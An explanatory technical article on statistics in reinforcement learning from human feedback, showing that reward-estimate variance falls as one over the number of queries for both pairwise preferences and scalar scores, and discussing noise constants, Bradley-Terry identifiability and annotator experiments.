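# How the variance of reward estimates changes with more pairwise preferences, compared with scalar scores

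## What is being estimated, and which variance is meant?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. For many tasks, such as doing a backflip or giving a helpful answer, most people can recognise a good result but few could write a formula for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead learns the reward from people's judgements. Each request for feedback, called a query, asks a person either to score one item (scalar feedback) or to choose the better of two (a pairwise preference). An item might be a short clip of a robot or a chatbot's answer to a prompt.

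Answering queries takes human time, so it matters how quickly the learned reward improves as their number grows, and whether scores or preferences improve it faster. In experiments, variance does not always fall with more answers, although one would expect it to. Some of the confusion arises because papers use "variance" for several different quantities.

### From human answers to a trained policy

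*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into two alternating phases. In the reward-learning phase, the current policy produces some behaviour, the system picks items from it, and a person answers queries about them. The system then fits a reward model to all the answers collected so far. This model is a function, nearly always a neural network, that gives any item a numeric reward. In the policy-training phase, the agent runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model's output in place of the missing reward. The new policy behaves differently, and its behaviour provides the items for the next queries.

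In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this loop up to deep neural networks. Their annotators compared clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per query. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons in less than an hour.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a language-model pipeline that starts with a model fine-tuned on human-written answers, fits a reward model to preferences, and then trains the policy with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model is often a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the prompt and answer (4,096 features in LLaMA 7B). In the simplest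 analysis, the features are fixed and only the weights are estimated from the feedback.

### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly the reward model fits the feedback, and training consists of lowering it. With scalar feedback this is ordinary regression. If a person gives item $x_i$ the score $y_i$ and the reward model gives it $\hat r(x_i)$, the loss over $n$ queries is the mean squared error:

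$$L_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - \hat r(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

A preference offers no target number to regress on, so the method needs an assumption that links rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the reward gap, the difference between the true rewards of the two items:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(r(A)-r(B)\bigr) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

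The S-shaped function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the choice the person actually made, averaged over queries. Writing $w_i$ for the chosen item and $l_i$ for the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r(w_i)-\hat r(l_i)\bigr)$$

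*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression (the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes) on reward differences. This is convenient because statisticians long ago worked out how logistic regression behaves. For example, if the reward model scores A 2 points above B, the query adds 0.13 to the total loss if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B.

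### Maximum likelihood and Fisher information

Minimising either loss is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 73 choose A. That result is very improbable if the gap is 0, and far less probable still if the gap is 3. It is most probable at a gap of $\ln(73/27)$, almost exactly 1, which is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate. Minimising the logistic loss gives the same estimate, because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum. Minimising squared error is also maximum likelihood, provided that scores scatter around the true reward in a bell curve of constant width.

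The location of the peak is the estimate, and its sharpness shows how far to trust it. If the likelihood falls away steeply on both sides, only a narrow range of gaps fits the data; if the top is nearly flat, very different gaps fit about equally well. Fisher information measures this sharpness. Formally it is the expected curvature (the negative second derivative) of the log-likelihood at the true parameter value, and it expresses how much one observation tells about the parameter. For a single preference, differentiating the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry formula twice with respect to the gap gives

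$$I = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing A. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, notes that this can never exceed 1/4, the value at an even split. For a single score whose noise has variance $s^2$, the information about that item's reward is $1/s^2$.

With many observations, the estimator's variance is approximately the inverse of the Fisher information per observation, divided by the number of observations. This variance measures how much the fitted reward would change if someone collected the same number of queries afresh. In the example, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.197, so 100 comparisons give a variance of about 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.23. The estimated gap of 1 could easily have come out as 0.8 or 1.2. As *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) points out, the inverse Fisher information is also the smallest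 asymptotic variance that any unbiased estimator can reach, so another unbiased fitting method would not reduce it.

A real reward model has many weights, and the single number becomes a matrix. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write it as a sum over the compared pairs:

$$\mathcal I = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})^{\top}$$

Here $\phi_{i,1}$ and $\phi_{i,2}$ are the feature lists of the two items in pair $i$. Each pair adds information only along the direction in which its two items differ. If every pair in a dataset differs in length and none differs in accuracy, the data can determine the weight on length very precisely but provide no information about the weight on accuracy. So a reward model has a separate estimator variance for each reward gap.

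All this assumes fixed features, a correct choice model and plenty of data. Shen and colleagues apply the formula only to the last layer of a deep network. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how accurate such local approximations are when the whole network is being trained.

### What preferences leave open

Adding 10 to every reward in a Bradley-Terry model doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities either. Preferences therefore can't determine whether two answers deserve 1 and 2 or 11 and 12, however many are collected. Xing proves that when the compared pairs link all the items into one connected network, and some set of rewards fits the choice probabilities exactly, that set is unique up to a constant added to every reward. In language-model data, the two answers in a pair normally share a prompt, so each prompt has its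 own free constant.

The likelihood is perfectly flat in the direction "raise everything together". Fisher information in that direction is zero, and the variance of a raw reward is infinite until somebody adds a convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero; Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. The variance of one item's reward depends on which convention the researcher picked, while shifting all rewards leaves the variance of a gap alone. Any comparison between scores and preferences should therefore be about gaps. The policy rarely suffers from the missing constant, since it only needs to know which behaviour is better. (An exception is a control task whose episodes vary in length, where a positive constant at every step would reward the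 agent merely for lasting longer.)

Scalar scores are measured in points on the rating scale, but pairwise preferences have no unit of their own, so the Bradley-Terry formula sets one through an assumption about noise. In the usual derivation, described by Kaufmann and colleagues, a person perceives each item's reward with a random error added and picks the item that looks better. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the logistic formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reaches the same formula by assuming that the noise in the reward gap follows a logistic distribution with scale 1. A reward gap of 1 is therefore a gap as large as the noise scale, which need not correspond to one point on a rating scale.

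*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying the reward weights and the noise (the "temperature") by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the choices alone cannot test an assumed noise scale. If careful annotators are half as noisy as hurried ones and have the same true rewards, a model fitted to the careful group will show reward gaps twice as large. An estimator variance of 0.05 from preferences is therefore in different units from a variance of 0.05 from scores out of ten. The two can be compared only after converting one to the other's units or dividing each gap by its own standard deviation.

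Pairwise preferences can be used to estimate the size of the reward gap between two items only because annotators' choices are noisy. If an annotator always picked the better item, their choices would show the order of the items but not the distances between them.

### Three quantities that papers call variance

Estimator variance, the one the theory covers, is how much the fitted gap would vary if a researcher collected the whole dataset repeatedly, with new queries and new answers each time. In a simulation, the researcher can do this and measure the variance directly. With real annotators there is normally only one dataset, so the researcher has to use the Fisher formula or the bootstrap, which imitates fresh datasets by drawing queries from the existing one with replacement and refitting each time.

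In practice, many systems compute ensemble disagreement, which is the variance of several reward models' predictions for the same item or pair. Christiano and colleagues trained three models, each on its own bootstrap sample, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation to the uncertainty in the reward, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. The Bayesian counterpart is posterior variance, the spread of the reward functions that remain plausible given the data and a prior assumption. With enough data and a correct model, posterior variance and estimator variance agree, by a classical theorem that Shen and colleagues cite. Otherwise they can differ. Three networks with the same architecture and the same gaps in their data may give similar predictions for items that none of them has learned to score accurately.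 Heavier regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero, can reduce an ensemble's disagreement without any extra queries. If the networks share one dataset and differ only in their random starting weights, their disagreement does not measure the effect of sampling different queries.

The third quantity, run-to-run spread, is how much the final policies vary in the task's true reward when a researcher repeats the experiment with different random seeds. Christiano and colleagues were describing this spread when they reported that training on learned rewards tended to be "less stable and higher variance" than training on the true reward, with a similar average. Their robotics curves averaged five runs and their Atari curves three.

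Run-to-run spread reflects everything that differs between seeds, including the queries sampled, the reward model's initialization, and chance in the agent's exploration. Even policies trained on the exact true reward vary across seeds. As an invented example, suppose policy training contributes a variance of 90 to final performance and errors in the learned reward contribute an independent 10. Ten times as many queries might cut the 10 to 1. The estimator variance would then fall by 90%, but the standard deviation across runs would fall only from 10 to about 9.5, a change too small to notice in five runs.

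The size of a reward error also doesn't reliably predict its effect on policy performance. An agent looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so if two very different behaviours are almost level, a tiny change in the reward model can make the agent switch between them. A large error about behaviour that the agent never tries may do no damage. The reward model also usually changes while the policy is learning from it, so the policy's objective shifts during training.

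Some papers on language models use "variance" to mean how widely a reward model's scores differ among answers sampled from one policy. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) mentions recent findings that language models learn better from rewards with high variance in this sense. That is plausible, since an agent learns little when all its answers earn the same reward. But this variance does not indicate whether the reward model would come out the same if someone collected the data again.

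### Bias, and the spread of a handful of runs

An estimate can have low variance and still be wrong. Its expected squared error is the sum of its variance and its squared bias, where bias is the difference between the average estimate over many hypothetical datasets and the truth. If annotators favour long answers regardless of quality, collecting more of their preferences reduces the variance of the reward estimate but not its bias towards long answers. The error floor is the part of the error that does not shrink as more queries of the same kind are added. This definition of bias assumes that a true reward exists, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that there may be none for subjective or inconsistent judgements, such as those of taste.

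Readers of experimental papers also need to check whether error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation describes how far individual runs lie from their average, and adding runs does not make it shrink. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, describes how precisely the experiment estimates the average. Five training runs whose policies score 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 have a standard deviation of 158 and a standard error of 71. The standard deviation is the relevant figure for how unreliable a single training run is, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. If results follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 158 from five runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 95 to 450.

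*The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Makarov, 2024) reports a small study of a simulated pendulum, with five runs per setting. The run-to-run spread fell as the number of scalar scores rose, but it did not fall steadily as the number of pairwise preferences rose.

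## How fast does the error fall with the number of queries?

If annotators choose the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the variance of the reward estimate falls in proportion to one over the number of queries. Scalar scores give the same rate, with a different constant factor. Makarov's pendulum study might suggest that preferences stop helping after a while, but estimation theory doesn't support that reading, at least for the reward itself.

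### Two items

Suppose a researcher wants to know the reward gap between A and B and spends all $N$ queries on that pair. In the preference version, $N$ annotators each make a choice, and a fraction $\hat p$ of them pick A. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is the log-odds of that fraction:

$$\hat g = \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

The fraction behaves like the average of $N$ tosses of a biased coin. Its variance is therefore $p(1-p)/N$, where $p$ is the true chance of the commoner choice. Taking log-odds stretches the errors, because the log-odds curve has slope $1/(p(1-p))$ at $p$. At an even split the slope is 4, so an error of 0.01 in the fraction becomes an error of 0.04 in the gap. Variances scale with the square of the slope:

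$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_{\text{pref}}) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^2} = \frac{1}{N\,p(1-p)}$$

The inverse Fisher information gives the same result. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) applies this calculation, known as the delta method, to yes-or-no measurements with other kinds of noise. The variance per observation is $p(1-p)/f^2$, where $f$ is the noise density at the threshold between no and yes. For logistic noise, $f$ equals $p(1-p)$, which gives the formula above.

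In the score version, the researcher collects $N/2$ scores for each item and subtracts one average from the other. If a single score has noise with standard deviation $s$, each average has variance $2s^2/N$. The variances of independent averages add, even when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_{\text{score}}) = \frac{4s^2}{N}$$

At a reward gap of 0, $p$ is one half and the variance from preferences is $4/N$, which equals the variance from scores when $s = 1$. At a gap of 1, $p$ is 0.731 and the variance from preferences is $5.09/N$, which is lower than the variance from scores once $s$ exceeds about 1.13. The standard deviation $s$ is in Bradley-Terry units. If one unit corresponds to two points on a ten-point scale, scores with a standard deviation of three points have $s = 1.5$.

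The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated gap when the true gap is 1.

| Queries | Preferences | Scores, $s=1$ | Scores, $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,600 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Quadrupling the number of queries halves the standard deviation in every column, so the noisier kind of feedback stays noisier by the same factor. Because the variance falls as 1/N, doubling the number of queries cuts the standard deviation by only 29%, a change that a small experiment could easily miss.

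The score formula is exact for any $N$, while the preference formula is an approximation for large $N$. If every annotator picks A, $\hat p = 1$ and the estimated gap is infinite. At a true gap of 1, all the answers agree in about 21% of datasets with five preferences, 4% of datasets with ten, and practically never with a hundred. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the 1957 condition for a finite estimate with any number of items. For every split of the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Regularisation guarantees a finite estimate even when the data don't meet this condition.

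### Why one bit per answer does not mean a slower rate

The advantage of scores over preferences doesn't necessarily grow with the number of queries, even though a score between 0 and 100 can convey more than six bits and a preference at most one. Most of the information in a noisy score is noise. An annotator who gives an answer 67 today might give it 58 tomorrow, so the exact digits provide little information about the answer's true reward.

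If each of $N$ answers carries Fisher information $I$, the variance of the reward estimate is about $1/(NI)$. Restricting each answer to one bit makes $I$ smaller, but the variance still falls as $1/N$.

How much smaller depends on the noise. Kipnis and Duchi consider someone who wants to estimate the mean of a bell curve but may record only one bit about each sample. They prove that the squared error can fall at best as $(\pi/2)\,\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The ordinary average of the full numbers achieves $\sigma^2/n$. Throwing away everything except one bit therefore costs about 57% more samples, provided the yes-or-no question sits close to the true mean. (The cost rises steeply when it doesn't, which for preferences means when one option is clearly better.)

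Kipnis and Duchi cite work on noiseless one-bit measurements in which the error falls exponentially, as in a guessing game where each question halves the remaining range. The 1/n rate for both scores and preferences therefore comes from the noise.

A related argument starts from the fact that anyone who has scores can convert them into preferences by checking which is higher. No processing can add information to data (this is the data processing inequality), so preferences should never beat scores. The argument overlooks how many items an annotator considers per query. Suppose that each look at an item carries bell-curve noise with standard deviation $s$, whether the annotator is scoring or comparing, and that A and B are nearly equal:

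- $N$ scores, averaged and subtracted, give a variance of $4s^2/N$.
- The same $N$ scores, matched up and converted into $N/2$ preferences, give $2\pi s^2/N$, or about $6.3s^2/N$.
- $N$ preferences collected directly give $\pi s^2/N$, or about $3.1s^2/N$.

The data processing inequality applies to converting scores into preferences, which loses exactly a factor of $\pi/2$. Direct preferences do better than the original scores because the annotator looks at both items in each query. The inequality also does not apply if people judge differently when comparing than when scoring, which is an empirical question.

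### Many items

A reward model has to rank many items, and most pairs will never come up for comparison. The standard result for this case comes from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume the following:

- Each of $d$ items has a fixed true reward. The rewards sum to zero and lie between $-B$ and $B$, for a known $B$.
- The chance of preferring one item to another is a known S-shaped function of their reward gap divided by a known noise scale $\tau$. This covers the Bradley-Terry model and also the Thurstone model, which uses bell-curve noise instead of logistic noise.
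- The researcher fixes all the pairs in advance, and they link the items into one connected comparison graph.
- The answers are independent, and there are enough of them (the theorem gives a minimum).

The theorems concern the minimax risk. This is the expected squared error, summed over the items, that the best possible estimator can guarantee for every set of rewards the assumptions allow. When the queries are spread evenly over all pairs, the result is

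$$c\,\tau^2\,\frac{d^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{total squared error} \;\le\; C\,\tau^2\,\frac{d^2}{n}.$$

The lower bound holds for any method, and maximum likelihood achieves the upper bound. The factors $c$ and $C$ depend on the shape of the noise and on $B/\tau$, but not on the number of items or queries. A less even choice of pairs can make the error much larger, but it still falls as $1/n$. When scalar scores are spread evenly over the items, the corresponding error is $s^2d^2/n$.

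The $d^2$ arises because more items mean fewer queries per item and more variances to add up. With $n$ scores and $d$ items, each item gets $n/d$ scores, so the variance of its average is $s^2d/n$, and the sum over all items is $s^2d^2/n$. With $n$ preferences, each item takes part in $2n/d$ comparisons, and the variance of its estimated reward is again proportional to $d/n$. Under either kind of feedback, twice as many items therefore require twice as many queries for the same accuracy per item.

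Proposition 5 of the paper, where Shah and colleagues compare scores with preferences, gives the total error as $d/n$ for both, but it should be $d^2/n$. For example, if ten items get ten scores each, with $s = 1$, each average has a variance of 0.1, so the total is 1, which matches $d^2/n$; $d/n$ would give 0.1. The mistake remains in the published journal version. Their first version, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), divides the total by $d$ before stating the same bound, so $d/n$ is correct there. The mistake affects both formulas equally, so the conclusion that scores and preferences scale identically still holds.

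The theorem also limits how often a dataset produces an unusually large error. For maximum likelihood, the chance that the total squared error exceeds $t$ times a bound of this form is at most $e^{-t}$, for any $t$ of at least 1. Fewer than one dataset in a hundred should therefore give an error more than five times the bound. If estimates from large preference datasets still vary widely, either the bound is large or one of the assumptions fails.

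Shah and colleagues checked the rate in a simulation. They drew true rewards for 8, 16, 32 or 64 items, picked pairs at random, generated choices from the Thurstone model with $B$ and $\tau$ both set to 1, and fitted the rewards by maximum likelihood. They varied the number of queries, $n$, from 128 to 8,192 and ran 20 repetitions per setting. The squared error fell in inverse proportion to $n$, and the curves for all four numbers of items converged when the error was rescaled by $n/d^2$. The simulation used the same choice model to generate and fit the data, so it tests the mathematics but not how human annotators behave.

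### How large the constants are

Because $n$ and $d$ drop out of the comparison, Shah and colleagues recommend choosing by noise alone, collecting preferences if they are much less noisy than scores and collecting scores otherwise. Their theorems don't determine exactly how much less noisy preferences must be, and they leave that question to future work. The 2014 version gives explicit numbers for the Thurstone model, but with $B = \tau = 1$ these only place the constant in front of $d/n$ between 0.00002 and about 10,000. In the simulations, the constants were between 0 and 9.

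In the easiest case one can work the constants out directly from the Fisher information. Suppose that all the rewards are nearly equal and the researcher compares every pair equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the total variance is then about

$$\frac{2(d-1)^2}{n}\ \text{ for preferences}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s^2\,d(d-1)}{n}\ \text{ for scores,}$$

once the scores too have been shifted to sum to zero. The two are equal when $s^2 = 2(d-1)/d$. With two items this gives the earlier break-even point of $s = 1$. With ten items the break-even point is 1.34, and for very large numbers of items it approaches 1.41. Scores thus become somewhat more attractive as the number of items grows, although the advantage soon levels off.

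This is because a comparison gives information about the difference between two rewards but not their sum. The sum is irrelevant when there are only two items, but with a hundred it would help to place both items relative to the other 98. Losing this information cancels the benefit of looking at two items per query. If judging an item adds the same Gaussian noise whether it is scored or compared, preferences need 21% fewer queries than scores for two items, 5% more for three, and 57% more for a large number, which is Kipnis and Duchi's factor of $\pi/2$.

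Letting annotators choose among more than two items doesn't change the rate either. Shah and colleagues extend their theorems to queries in which an annotator picks the best of $m$ items, with $m$ small. The total error still falls as $d^2/n$, and $m$ affects only the constants.

### Later bounds and confidence intervals

For the general case, Shah and colleagues conjectured that the error from preferences depends on the choice of pairs in the same way as the error from numerical measurements of the differences ("A is better by 1.3"). Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* improved all the earlier lower bounds and confirmed one direction of the conjecture, that preferences can't do better than the conjectured rate.

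A researcher with a single dataset usually wants a confidence interval for a particular gap, and for two items the variance formula gives one. In the earlier example, where 73 of 100 people choose A, the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. If 7,300 of 10,000 choose A, it runs from 0.95 to 1.04.

With many items this is harder to justify, because the textbook theory assumes a fixed number of unknowns, and each new item in a preference dataset adds its own unknown reward. Fang and colleagues survey what statisticians have proved for this situation. Some results establish uniform consistency, which means that the largest error among all the items goes to zero, not just the average error. When the pairs form a random network, this holds as soon as each item has on the order of $\log d$ opponents. That is close to the minimum possible, since with fewer opponents some items would have no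 comparisons at all. Other results show that the errors follow a bell curve, which is needed to construct confidence intervals. Fang and colleagues call a 2023 proof of this by Gao and colleagues, for nearly the sparsest random networks, a breakthrough.

Real comparison data rarely look like a random network, because some items appear in many comparisons and others in hardly any. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues still listed a unified theory for such uneven networks as an open problem. The following month, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proved uniform consistency for general fixed sets of pairs. It also showed that estimated reward gaps follow a bell curve if the network is also sufficiently balanced.

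Choices may depend on circumstances as well as on the items, as when annotators favour whichever answer appears first. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons* (Yan, 2025) estimates such an effect together with the rewards, using home advantage in sport as the motivating example. The estimated rewards are centred on the truth, but the estimated effect has a bias that is not negligible relative to its spread, so its confidence interval needs to be corrected. When earlier answers influence which pair comes next, the answers are no longer independent draws and the standard proofs do not apply. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives convergence rates and bell-curve limits for this case.

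### From separate items to a reward model

This item-by-item theory does not apply directly to the usual language-model data. HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, has about 160,000 comparisons covering 320,000 answers, by Fang and colleagues' count. Nearly every answer appears in only one comparison, so the comparison graph consists almost entirely of isolated pairs. If each answer had its own reward, those rewards could not be estimated from these comparisons.

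A reward model avoids this by computing all the rewards from one shared set of weights, so every comparison gives information about the weights, even if its two answers never reappear. The error then depends on the number of weights, $k$, instead of the number of items. Suppose the features are fixed and the dataset has $n$ preferences, which together determine all the weights. The Fisher matrix then implies that the variance of a pair's estimated gap, multiplied by that pair's $p(1-p)$, averages $k/n$ over the dataset, whatever the features are. If most choices are close to even, $p(1-p)$ is about $1/4$, so the average variance of a gap is about $4k/n$.

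As a rough illustration, with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and 160,000 near-even preferences, the average variance is about 0.10 and the standard deviation of a typical gap is 0.32. A true gap of 0.3 would then be hard to tell from zero. Four times the data would reduce the standard deviation to 0.16 and make the same gap fairly clear. These figures leave out any error from training the rest of the network, and they apply to pairs like those in the dataset. The variance can be much larger for unfamiliar pairs.

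With scalar scores, the variance also falls in proportion to one over the number of queries. Fitting $k$ weights to $n$ scores gives predicted rewards with an average variance of $s^2k/n$.

### From reward errors to policies

An agent doesn't need the reward for its own sake. It needs a good policy, and one might worry that preferences are adequate for ranking items but too weak for reinforcement learning. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that for a broad class of problems the worry is unfounded. Their method places an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the human annotators. The algorithm asks for numerical rewards as usual, and the interface works them out from preferences:

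1. At the start, the agent acts at random once. The resulting behaviour serves as a fixed reference. The interface also keeps a list of all the reward functions that are still compatible with the answers so far.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of some new behaviour, the interface checks how far the functions on the list disagree about the gap between that behaviour and the reference. If they nearly agree, it returns the gap without consulting anyone.
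3. If they disagree, annotators compare the new behaviour with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a gap, as in the two-item case, and returns that number.
4. It then removes the reward functions that fit the recorded gaps badly.

Using the reference as the zero point costs nothing in tasks of fixed length.

Wang and colleagues prove that the agent needs exactly as many interactions with its environment as it would with true rewards, provided that the algorithm tolerates small reward errors. If it tolerates errors of size $\epsilon_r$, the number of preference queries is at most of order

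$$\frac{D^2}{\alpha^2\,\epsilon_r^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $D$ measures how complex the possible reward functions are (roughly the number of weights, for a linear reward), and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. The $\epsilon_r^2$ is the familiar rate in another form. Since squared error falls as one over the number of queries, halving the tolerated error takes four times as many. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent trains, whereas an annotator who had to label every episode would have more work with every hour of training.

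The theorem compares preferences with rewards that the environment supplies automatically, not with scores from people, so it doesn't show which kind of human feedback needs fewer queries. It also requires a list of reward functions that contains the true one and a way to search that list, and a large neural network doesn't guarantee either. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the general approach of using standard algorithms as building blocks, and aims to avoid asking a person for feedback in every round.

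Two of Wang and colleagues' lemmas show that the equivalence can fail. The best policy may be impossible to identify from choices if the curve that links reward gaps to choice probabilities is unknown, or if the choices contain no noise. In an invented example, one action always leads to outcome B, and another leads to A with a 60% chance and to C otherwise. Annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two gaps are 1 and 2, and the safe action is better by 0.2. Under another curve, the same percentages might mean gaps of 1 and 1.4, which would make the gamble slightly better. If annotators always chose A over B and B over C, no number of comparisons would show which action is better. Scores would, as long as equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in reward.

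For language models, the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point improves the rate for both kinds of feedback. It reduces the number of samples needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable reward from the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case to the order of $1/\epsilon$, if the data cover the behaviour of the best policy. With the penalty, small errors in the reward move the policy only slightly, and the loss grows with the square of the error. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports that earlier researchers established this faster rate both for directly observed rewards and for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

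## Are people's comparisons less noisy than their scores?

Since the error falls at the same rate for scores and preferences, the better format is the one with less noise per answer, or per minute of the annotator's time. The idea that people compare more reliably than they score goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Most experiments support it, but the advantage is often small, and in some tests scores did just as well.

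### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small jobs. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned each worker to score items or compare pairs. Five tasks had known correct answers: how much of a box a circle fills, a person's age from a photograph, the distance between two American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, and the pitch of a piano note. The other two asked for opinions on advertising tag-lines and on how relevant images were to a search for "Internet".

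To compare the formats, they converted the scores into preferences by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher, and counted a tie as half an error. In the two opinion tasks, the "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. The times are medians for completing a whole task.

| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted scores | Time, comparisons | Time, scores |
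|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Sounds | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had lower error than scores in six of the seven tasks, and workers finished the comparison version faster in all seven. But the difference in error was large only for circles and sounds. With about 50 workers per format, differences of two to four points could be due to chance, including the one on tag-lines that favours scores.

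For the circles, if the noise follows a bell curve and all pairs are equally hard, error rates of 6% for direct comparisons and 17% for separate scores mean that the noise in the difference between two scores was about 1.6 times as large as the noise in a comparison. Part of this may be rounding. Someone who scores two circles separately may put both at 30% of the box, even though people can often tell which is bigger when they see the two together.

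Converting scores into preferences throws away the size of each difference, which is the main attraction of scores. Shah and colleagues therefore also estimated the items' true values from the original scores, for the three tasks where this was possible. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group and fitted a model to their answers. The average squared error per item, with the largest true value rescaled to 1, was:

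- 0.350 with scores and 0.358 with preferences for spelling,
- 0.330 with scores and 0.168 with preferences for distances,
- 0.508 with scores and 0.444 with preferences for sounds.

Scores did slightly better than comparisons on spelling, but the margins of error are about 0.04, so the two are effectively tied. The margins also overlap for sounds, so only the result for distances is clear.

Preferences recovered the order of the items better than scores did in all three tasks. For distances, Kendall's tau (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one unrelated to the true order) was 0.547 with preferences and 0.085 with scores. The latter means that the combined scores put only about 54% of pairs in the right order, even though individual workers' scores had ordered consecutive pairs correctly 80% of the time. This may be because a few workers guessed distances that were far too large. Such guesses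 can dominate an average of five people, whereas a preference counts as one vote however badly the worker misjudges the distances.

### Personal scales and drifting standards

A score depends partly on the item and partly on how the rater uses the scale. Suppose that a rater's score for A is

$$y_A = r(A) + b + e_A,$$

where $r(A)$ is the true reward, $b$ is the rater's personal offset, and $e_A$ is the error in judging this particular item. A lenient rater has a positive $b$ and a harsh one a negative $b$. If the same rater also scores B, the difference between the two scores is

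$$y_A - y_B = r(A) - r(B) + e_A - e_B,$$

and the offset has gone. In a direct comparison it cancels for the same reason, because the annotator judges both items by one standard.

As an example, let the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the item errors one of 0.8. A single score then has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For two nearly equal items and $N$ queries, the variance of the estimated gap is:

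- $4/N$ if a different person gives each score,
- $2.56/N$ if each person scores both items, so that the offsets cancel,
- about $2.0/N$ if people compare the items directly, with the same error per item.

So most of the saving comes from having the same person judge both items, whichever format they use. In the Mechanical Turk results, each converted pair came from a single worker, so any constant offset in that worker's scores had already cancelled. Such offsets can't explain why converted scores had more errors on circles. Something about judging items separately must have added noise.

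Offsets can be large even among experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting rated paintings from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although they had all studied reference paintings for each level beforehand. Each panel of five judged a different category of painting, which may explain some of this range. The specialists also differed in how often they used the ends of the scale, with 1s and 5s making up from 10% to 81% of their ratings.

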